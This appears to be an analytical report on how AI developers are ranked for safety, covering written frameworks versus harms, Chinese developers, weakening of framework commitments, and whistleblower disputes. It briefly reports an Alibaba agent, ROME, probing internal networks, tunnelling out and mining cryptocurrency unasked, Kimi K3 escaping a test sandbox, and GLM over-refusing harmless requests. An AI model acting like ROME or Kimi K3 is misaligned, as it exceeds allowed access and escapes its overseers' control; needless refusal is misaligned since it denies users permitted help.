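In Summer 2025, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.15 on frameworks and trailed it by 0.20 on harms. OpenAI would therefore have ranked first if harms made up more than 43% of a score based on these two domains. This is the only one of the three editions in which giving harms more weight could change the leader.

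By the Winter 2025 edition, published that December, OpenAI's harms score had fallen by 1.23 points, more than a full letter grade. Google DeepMind now scored higher than OpenAI on harms and only 0.10 points lower on frameworks, so it would have ranked above OpenAI if harms carried more than 23% of the weight. But in all three editions, the same three companies hold the top three places however much weight harms carry.

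News about OpenAI probably explains some of its fall. *The Guardian* reported on the Raine family's lawsuit in August 2025, after the panel had finished its summer grades. That winter, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicide and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". Reviewers had apparently begun to take the lawsuits into account, even though the harms domain did not yet have an indicator for incidents.

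In Winter 2025, the institute also replaced two one-off measures of how well models resist attack with the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. One of the dropped measures came from the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, and the other came from Cisco. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight at the same time.

DeepSeek shows how much such changes can matter. Its harms score nearly doubled, from 0.85 to 1.67, although its main model in both editions was R1. The two dropped measures covered adversarial testing, where the Future of Life Institute had said in the summer that DeepSeek stood out for its high failure rates. DeepSeek's products had probably not become twice as safe in five months. In Summer 2026, with a newer model and two more indicators, its grade dropped back to a D-.

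Among the seven companies in all three editions, the rank correlation between frameworks and harms was 0.92 in Summer 2025, 0.71 in Winter 2025 and 0.76 in Summer 2026. The two rankings agreed less in the later editions, but the indicators and reviewers also changed, so this does not show that companies' products match their words less closely than before.

### Small panels and different dangers

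The Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain in Winter 2025, and that edition's harms scores appear to be averages of exactly three grades. If so, changing one reviewer's grade by a full letter would move a company's score by 0.33. A shift of that size on frameworks would be enough to close the gap between the letter values for xAI and Z.ai.

A drawback of using one panel for both domains is that a reviewer who trusts a company may both read its framework generously and excuse its incidents, which would make the two orders look more alike than they should. The agreement about the top three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected raters had graded the two domains. The disagreement about the lower six is harder to explain this way, because a reviewer's general opinion of a company would tend to bring its two grades closer together.

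The benchmarks and incidents also leave a lot out. One reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees, and gives effects on education and the environment as examples of what is missing. It suggests treating benchmark results as a minimum standard.

The two domains also cover different dangers. Safety frameworks address catastrophes, while most of the incidents in the harms domain involve self-harm, sexual images or the treatment of children. The misuse limit in xAI's framework concerns mass deaths and enormous economic damage, so the Grok images would not have reached it. xAI can therefore rank fifth on frameworks and joint last on harms without having broken a promise in its framework. The harms grades might be all that matters to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, while a regulator worried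 about biological weapons could reasonably give them little weight.

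## Chinese developers and others that publish little

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published safety frameworks, so a rater who scores written policy has no framework to assess for them. Z.ai and Mistral promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Z.ai confirmed in its 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute that it still had no official framework. The four companies' rankings depend partly on how a rater treats missing frameworks.

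### Blank, D- or zero

SaferAI leaves out any company without a framework. AI Lab Watch gives a zero for any practice it finds no public sign of, which is probably the main reason DeepSeek scored 1%. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Model tests don't depend on what a company publishes, because the tester needs only the model.

Leaving companies out of a ranking can make those that publish look worse. Cohere came last of twelve in SaferAI's study, with 8%. If SaferAI had also given a score of zero to Alibaba, DeepSeek and the six Seoul signatories without a framework, Cohere would have come twelfth of twenty. A company that expects a low score can therefore avoid last place by publishing nothing.

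The choice of how to treat a missing framework also affects any ranking that combines policy with conduct. The table shows the average of Z.ai's grades for frameworks and current harms under three such treatments. On the same average, Meta scores 1.2 and xAI scores 0.5.

| Treatment of the missing framework | Frameworks | Harms | Z.ai's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, so only harms count | – | 1.7 | 1.7 | Ahead of Meta and xAI |
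| The institute's D- | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Level with Meta, ahead of xAI |
| Counted as zero | 0 | 1.7 | 0.85 | Behind Meta, ahead of xAI |

Alibaba has the same grades, so it moves in the same way. DeepSeek passes xAI only if its missing framework is left out.

The best treatment depends on what the score is meant to measure. A zero is fair if the score measures public accountability, because nobody can hold a company to a document they can't read. A zero is less reliable as a measure of what the company does. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

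Z.ai told the institute that it has a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai also said it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but has not published it because the field is changing quickly. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given the EU AI Office a framework that raters cannot see. Outsiders can't check any of this, but it is a reason to label such scores "nothing published" instead of "nothing done".

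### Chinese law as a substitute for company policy

Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary promises partly because the state already regulates them. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University of China and the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

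Chinese law substitutes for company policy best in content labeling. A binding 2025 standard requires a visible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden data identifying the provider in every AI-generated file. This legal duty is stronger than a promise because regulators can suspend a service or impose fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover under the country's main digital laws. The grading sheet records no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. It credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with watermarking because the standard applies to them, but it doesn't show that each company complies.

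The law on incident reporting is a weaker substitute. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the incident to the authorities. The institute notes that these rules mainly control information and have no direct link to catastrophic risks. The reports also go to the government, so they do not help outside raters.

China's technical standards for AI are mostly voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met binding rules, so ignoring them is risky. For example, one standard describes how to conduct the security assessment that a provider needs for its generative AI service.

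None of this covers much of what a safety framework is for. When the institute gathered its evidence, China had no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. A binding rule in Shenzhen requires developers to assess high-risk systems in advance, but it does not apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. National guidance discusses weapons and loss of control, but regulators cannot enforce it.

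All three companies have also signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments include defining baselines for risk and assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". DeepSeek still got an F for frameworks, so Z.ai and Alibaba probably owe their slightly better grade to their dedicated safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute says the rating of each of the three companies "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". This may explain why none of them scored lower, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek got a D- for harms while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, because the same national laws apply to all three.

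Chinese rules may also protect users abroad less than users in China. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Censorship is different from safety, but the result suggests that raters should not assume Chinese law makes a developer's model behave the same way in every language.

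### What the C- grades rest on

Z.ai and Alibaba pass Meta and xAI when harms get enough weight. The best evidence for that rise is Z.ai's and Alibaba's benchmark results. The table uses the same four sets of benchmarks as before, and lower scores are better on the last set.

| Model | Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety | Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
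| Qwen3.6 Max | Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |

Qwen has the highest HELM Safety score of the eight models with results, and GLM has the highest AIR-Bench score, in each case ahead of the American models.

GLM may owe some of its first place on AIR-Bench to refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refuses too much can do well on it. GLM had the lowest score on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. It scored 0.46, and the next lowest score was 0.75.

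GLM and Qwen both did poorly on the benchmark closest to the dangers that safety frameworks cover, a set of hazardous, expert-level questions about viruses. On a scale where 100 is worst, GLM scored 98.4 and Qwen 99.5, which suggests that they refused almost none of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Qwen's 99.5, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

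Qwen's result on the last set of benchmarks also depends on how the scorers handled a missing number. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests, but Qwen has no result for one of them, which measures resistance to attacks on AI agents. The published ranking averages Qwen's other five scores and puts Qwen fifth of eight, ahead of Gemini and DeepSeek, whose averages include their bad results on the sixth test. On the five tests that all eight models took, Qwen comes seventh. To stay ahead of Gemini on all six tests, Qwen would have needed a score below 64.5 on the missing one, and only the Anthropic and OpenAI models scored that low.

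Benchmarks don't fully explain the gap between DeepSeek and the other two either. DeepSeek's AIR-Bench and TrustLLM scores are almost the same as Gemini's, yet Google DeepMind got a C for harms. DeepSeek's handling of a data leak may have counted against it. Security researchers found one of its databases open to anyone. It held more than a million records, including users' chats. The database was closed within about half an hour of their warning, but DeepSeek never replied.

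### Alibaba's agent and a misplaced answer

The main incident on Alibaba's record occurred during a routine training run, when an experimental agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks, opened a tunnel to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the research team noticed it, and the researchers later described the episode in their own paper.

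The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the incident. Alibaba deserves some credit for disclosing it, because outsiders might never have learned of it otherwise. But the grading sheet seems to contain a mistake in Alibaba's favor. It lists five emergency measures for Alibaba, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and cites the company survey, which Alibaba did not answer. The list matches Z.ai's answer almost word for word.

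Reviewers may therefore have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference this made. Z.ai's full answers were in an appendix, and the report praises its incident response, so the mistake may not have lowered Z.ai's grade.

The rest of the case for the two companies is the lack of reports against them. The sheet lists only one incident for Z.ai, in which a Chinese government agency publicly named its chatbot for collecting more data than users had authorized. It lists no lawsuits over deaths for either company. Their products may do less harm, but incident records miss much of what happens outside the English-speaking world.

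If Z.ai and Alibaba had received the same D- for harms as DeepSeek, they would still pass xAI once harms made up 30% of a score based on frameworks and harms. They would no longer pass Meta, however much harms counted. Their place above Meta therefore depends on a single letter grade, which is based partly on a lack of published information.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Government testers have examined DeepSeek and Moonshot more closely than Alibaba and Z.ai. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* describes a 2025 comparison in which three DeepSeek models trailed four American ones on almost every benchmark, including those for security. This supports DeepSeek's low harms grade, although the models are now old. The Trump administration ordered the comparison, and the US commerce secretary presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI",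 so independent confirmation would be useful.

A joint British and American test in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as national rivalry. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Kimi K3 outperformed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but that result concerns GLM's ability, not its safeguards.

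These results weaken the idea that Chinese regulation ensures strong safeguards against severe misuse. They also show why refusal rates are an incomplete measure of danger. A less capable model that helps every attacker may do less damage than a more capable one that usually refuses but can be tricked by a skilled attacker. The less capable model loses this advantage as its developer catches up.

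Outside testing also fills gaps in the incident record. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, reports that Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during security tests in the UK, but did no direct harm. Some Chinese models may have clean records only because nobody has tested them in this way.

### Safety work that a policy score would miss

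A developer can also make a model safer without writing any policy. Suppose a company with no safety framework removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data to limit misuse, then releases the model's weights. It reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, which is still well above the 30% its previous model scored.

A score based on written policy would give this hypothetical company no credit, because it made a decision about one model and did not publish a commitment about future ones. Refusal tests could also miss the change, since they measure whether a model refuses to help with an attack, not whether it is able to help.

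Leaving some knowledge out of training would suit a model with public weights. Users who download the model can train it to stop refusing, but teaching it what it never learned takes more work.

Still, the company would have given up only a sixth of the improvement over its previous model (10 of 60 points), and the new model would remain far better at hacking than the old one. The company would also have disclosed the removal, although outsiders with the weights could check only the 80%, not the 90%. A fair rater would credit the removal and record separately that the model's hacking ability rose sharply.

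### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 index, told Axios that the index's approach penalizes open-weight developers. It argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that outsiders can scrutinize open models, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators do favor closed models. One covers whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is always possible with public weights unless the developer has made the safeguards resist tampering. The institute found no such protection at Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. In its survey, the institute also asks companies whether they can withdraw a model worldwide. Z.ai says it can, but that can only apply to its own service, because nobody can recall copies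 people have already downloaded. Another indicator favors Mistral because it gives credit for letting customers run a model privately.

Open weights do not explain Mistral's F for harms, because Z.ai also releases the weights of its frontier model and got a C-. On AIR-Bench, Mistral's open-weight model scored 0.40, compared with 0.78 for DeepSeek's and 0.94 for Z.ai's. A business may well add its own controls to a Mistral model, but someone who wants to misuse it will not.

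Releasing weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. Meta published one while releasing the weights of its main models. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. It trained versions to be better at biology and cyberattacks, to estimate the worst a user could do with the models, and published the findings. Mistral arguably needs such tests more than a closed developer does, because it can't take back a model that turns out to be dangerous.

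Mistral could also object to the judges. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may have hurt Mistral on existential safety, since its leaders play down such risks. The objection is weaker on harms, where Mistral came last on four sets of benchmarks that other organizations designed.

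## Whether developers keep to what they wrote

Raters can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises, but developers that publish little leave few promises to check. If developers with better documents also kept their promises more reliably, ranking them by documents or by conduct would produce much the same order.

The White House study gives this idea some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic did the most to keep promises that every company had made in the same form. Safety frameworks are different because each company writes its own and can change it at any time. A fair test of follow-through therefore has to cover both the promises a developer breaks and those it rewrites before the time comes to keep them.

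### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how frameworks change. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions, which gave Zhu twelve pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Across those pairs, Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

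For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the newer one. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what the company must do in response to a test result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong did not count. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

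One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to cover AI that speeds up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, the company removed both the number and the dates, and now compares progress with "historical rates". Zhu counts this as a weakening because it is now harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, although Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

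Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Leaving out the mixed changes lowers the figure to 70%.

Companies often explained these changes poorly. Eight of the twelve revisions came with a published explanation, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, counting additions. Someone who read only the explanations could not have fully identified 64% of those changes. For 34%, the company named the general topic without making clear what had changed or in which direction, and for the other 30%, it did not even mention the topic.

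Companies did not fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If naming the general topic counts as disclosure, the figures fall to 33% and 30%, and the gap almost disappears. Companies therefore seem to have described weakenings more vaguely, rather than leaving them out more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that the people who write these explanations may simply be more eager to talk about what they have added.

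### Better-scored frameworks weakened more

Zhu reports the direction of changes for each revision. Adding up a company's revisions gives its weakening share, the percentage of material changes to existing commitments that weakened them. The table shows these shares beside the order of the same five companies in SaferAI's study.

| Company | Place in SaferAI's order | Commitments weakened | Commitments strengthened | Weakening share | Place, lowest share first |
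|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 23 | 17 | 58% | 2 |
| xAI | 5 | 43 | 23 | 65% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 103 | 14 | 88% | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 5 |

The two rankings have a rank correlation of -0.5. The two companies with the best written policies weakened the largest share of the commitments they changed.

Five companies are too few to show that good policies are more likely to be watered down. Two random rankings of five companies would have a correlation of -0.5 or lower about 22% of the time. Adding Microsoft (69%) and Naver (73%), the other two developers with revisions, changes the correlation to about -0.3. The result does count against the idea that a high written-policy score signals lasting commitments.

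Some of the other ways to count would seem fairer to Anthropic and OpenAI. The weakening share excludes commitments that stayed the same and new commitments, of which Anthropic added 48. SaferAI scored the frameworks as they stood in October 2025, so only later revisions show what happened to the text it graded. The next table shows the results of each alternative.

| Company | Weakening share | Additions counted as strengthenings | Weakenings as a share of all earlier commitments | Weakening share since October 2025 |
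|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 46% | 14% | 22% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | 58% | 39% | 32% | 38% |
| xAI | 65% | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| Anthropic | 88% | 62% | 73% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 94% | 71% | 73% | – |
| Rank correlation with SaferAI | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.6 | -0.4 |

OpenAI has no figure in the last column because Zhu found no new version of its framework after April 2025. Anthropic does badly on every measure. Counting additions helps Meta most, because Meta added 57 commitments in its April 2026 revision.

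### How much the weakening shares prove

A more detailed policy can be weakened in more places. The versions of Anthropic's framework that Zhu started from contained 73 and 69 commitments, while the other four companies' frameworks contained between 33 and 49. Using percentages corrects for the number of commitments but not for their strength. If a company has promised to pause training, almost any change to that promise will weaken it, whereas a company that has said it "may" consult outside experts has plenty of room to strengthen its commitment. SaferAI gives high marks for firm and specific wording, so the frameworks it rates highly had more room to weaken.

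This probably explains part of the negative correlation. But the written-policy score is still an unreliable guide to conduct, because a rater who credited Anthropic with a firm promise in 2025 would have been wrong to expect the promise to last.

Anthropic's 88% also covers only its two largest rewrites. The company published marked-up copies showing every edit for five smaller revisions, and Zhu traced only one. In that revision, 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. Including it would leave Anthropic's share at 88%, but the small number of changes suggests that most of the weakening happened in a few big steps.

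Meta's share may be slightly too low. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The new file omitted the words "match or" from the description of the models it covers, so a model that only equaled the best existing ones was no longer covered. Zhu lists this and one other material edit separately from the numbered revisions. If both count as weakenings, Meta's share rises to 50%, which is still the lowest of the five.

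Zhu also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's decision to review its framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six, counts as much as the removal of a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

A Claude model first coded the changes, and Zhu then settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu repeated the first pass three times, the runs agreed closely on the direction of changes, at 0.90 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and found weakening shares of 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in the final codes. The true shares could be several percentage points lower, but that difference is much smaller than the 42-point gap between Meta and Anthropic.

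The models agreed much less with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change. Agreement was about 0.6, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the 64% figure is less certain than the weakening shares. Anthropic's share came out second worst, even though all the coders were Anthropic models and might have been expected to favor it.

### Openness about revisions

Companies with better frameworks do somewhat better at explaining their revisions. OpenAI did not fully identify 57% of its material changes, compared with 62% for Anthropic, 63% for Google DeepMind and 67% for Meta. xAI comes last because it published no explanation for any of its four revisions. This order has a rank correlation of 0.8 with SaferAI's ranking, although only 10 percentage points separate the first four companies.

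The figure for Anthropic leaves out revisions published with marked-up copies, which no other developer provides. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, in February 2026. That revision contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic's announcement, though long, fully identified only 28 of them. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

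In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit in its framework with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. The limit had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before deployment. A reader could discover the change only by comparing the old and new documents.

In these results, Anthropic is more open than xAI about changing its commitments, but it weakened a larger share of those it changed. A single trustworthiness score would mix these two qualities together. A rater who cares about accountability might forgive a weakening that the company explains, but an explanation should not satisfy a rater who wants to know which safeguards will exist next year.

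California's SB 53 does not solve the problem, because it requires a company to justify a material change but not to list every commitment affected. Companies did not fully identify 60% of changes in the three explained revisions before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five since then. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it shows no improvement. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list each change and its direction.

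### The promise to pause

The best-known weakening concerns Anthropic's commitment, in its first framework in September 2023, to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. Zhu found that Anthropic had already loosened this wording in October 2024, when it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company's list of changes did not mention this.

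Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training in some circumstances. Under the version of its policy published that month, it will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some cases. Zhu counts both changes as announced because Anthropic explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments.

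In their July 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to the change. They called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and argued that if each company's restraint depends on its competitors, every company has a reason to lower its standards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it as an improvement. He argues that a careful company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to less careful ones. The old policy would probably have required protection against state hackers within about two years, and he thought Anthropic could not achieve that without slowing down drastically. He also accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer promise than it had intended.

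Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy put pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed certain thresholds, because concluding that it had might have forced the company to stop work. He felt this pressure, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. If he is right, a stricter promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest, but a rater who scores written policy gives credit only for the strictness.

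Instead of removing the promise, a company could let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would reduce the pressure on its own staff. Anthropic has done this only in part. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company must obtain an independent review of its new risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also point out that the old policy had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to include cases where competitors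 were about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about what it will do than to retain a promise it would not follow. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. It also published a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Williams and Freund think the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors respond.

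### Other companies' conditions

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic made a similar change, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protections. It stated this clearly in its list of changes. Google DeepMind added its clause about comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also concluded that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

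Meta revised its framework in April 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic did. Under the old version, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It may now release one if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or below. Zhu counts this as a mixed change, because Meta weakened the consequence of reaching the threshold but also required evidence that the safeguards could withstand attack.

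One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks generally. The retreat cannot have caused OpenAI's change, which came earlier, in 2025. It may have influenced Meta's, but Meta could easily have begun such a large rewrite before February.

A joint pause remains possible in principle. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. None of the companies has offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, their statements all depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms they can verify.

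It is unclear how much credit the old promises deserved in a ranking. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the points SaferAI gave Anthropic for its policy on halting development were little help in predicting what Anthropic would do. A rater who now removes those points would then be penalizing Anthropic for admitting that it is unwilling to pause alone, while an equally unwilling competitor could keep its points by leaving its promise in place.

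The critics can reply that the promise did some good even if Anthropic might have broken it, because the threat of embarrassment gave staff a reason to finish safeguards on time. Karnofsky agrees that the old policy pushed the company to make its models harder to misuse for biological weapons. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, so nobody can know what it would have done.

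### Grok 4 and its missing system card

xAI's failure to publish a system card with Grok 4 is a plainer case of a company not doing what it had written. Its framework was still a draft when it released the model. xAI might argue that a draft does not bind it, but outsiders had no other version to rely on.

When xAI finished the framework in August 2025, it weakened 17 commitments and strengthened 10. One of the weakened commitments had provided for outside testers to attack the model's safeguards.

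The Grok 4 case partly supports the ranking by written policy, because xAI failed to keep a promise and also has the lowest SaferAI score of the five companies. But that promise was one of xAI's better-rated ones.

### Whistleblowing policies and whistleblowers

Policy and conduct can be compared more closely on whistleblowing, because the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on both. It checked each company's written protections against 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously, and scored each item from 0 to 10. It listed known disputes with employees separately. The table covers evidence up to June 3, 2026.

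| Company | Policy score, of 10 | Protection from non-disclosure agreements, of 10 | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | No publicly reported retaliation since mid-2025 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | An engineer alleges unfair dismissal after protesting military work |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | An executive lost her job after opposing a planned product |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | Enforced an agreement not to criticize the company |
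| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | A leak about staff privacy, but no retaliation listed |

Meta has the clearest mismatch between written policy and conduct. It earned full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation and for protecting employees who report in good faith, while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either.

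The detailed policy scores did contain a warning. Meta scored 0 on whether it states that such agreements cannot prevent someone from reporting a safety problem, while Anthropic and Google each scored 9. Averaging this item with 28 others hid the weakness that mattered most in the Wynn-Williams case. The dispute is about a memoir rather than a dangerous AI model, so it is indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a safety researcher, but it does show that Meta is willing to use these agreements against a critic.

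The other cases are harder to judge. OpenAI fired the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Google denies that it dismissed the engineer for expressing opinions. A London tribunal has rejected another Google employee's claim that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager, so a rater who counted every accusation would have marked Google down for a case it won.

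A clean record may mean very little for companies with low policy scores. The Future of Life Institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which scored between 0 and 0.5 on policy, but employees with no safe way to report a problem may never do so. No company in the index earned any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how many people report problems and what happens to them afterward. Without such figures, outsiders mainly see the cases that reach a court or a newspaper.

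### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, and a week later the researchers published a letter disputing OpenAI's reasons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, as the letter's addressees.

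OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not explain more specifically what the researchers had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

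The researchers say they did not mishandle information. Korbak recalls being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems' behavior monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

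Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. The messages to METR would help settle the dispute, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Until more of this evidence is public, a rater should record the dismissals as disputed rather than as a broken promise.

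The researchers also warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because staff who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot tell what is safe to say to an outside evaluator. A fuller explanation from OpenAI would make this clearer to them.

OpenAI's written policy also had a gap here. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, while it gave Anthropic and Google 10. Korbak describes the researchers' contact with METR as ordinary work, so they were not necessarily whistleblowers. But the 0 concerned the same kind of relationship with outside safety bodies that led to the dispute, and OpenAI's overall policy score was still almost as high as Anthropic's.

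The dismissals came too late to affect the July 2026 index, but they might not have changed OpenAI's rank anyway. If the panel had lowered OpenAI's governance grade by a full letter, its overall score would have dropped from 2.28 to about 2.11, still ahead of Google DeepMind's 2.01. With everything else unchanged, OpenAI would have fallen to third only with an F for governance.

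## Whether skill at documentation raises a developer's rank

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the three companies with the best grades for safety frameworks are also the top three overall. They may rank so high partly because they have the staff, skill and willingness to write policies and answer raters' questions.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Developers with good documents could rank higher simply because good writing raises their scores. If a company hired skilled policy writers to describe its existing practices in the terms raters look for, its score would rise without its models becoming any safer.

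Alternatively, a company may both test its models and write a plan because its managers worry about dangerous models. The plan is then a sign of care, but giving the same plan to a careless company would not make it careful.

Writing a policy may also improve practice. To write a testing schedule, a company has to decide who will run the tests, and staff can point to the schedule if a deadline slips. If it does improve practice, conduct should get better after the company publishes the policy, mostly on the subjects the policy covers.

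To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence that the company does not write itself, such as outside model tests.

| Explanation | Do companies with better policies do better on outside tests? | Do a company's test results improve after it gets help writing a better policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only raises the score | No | No |
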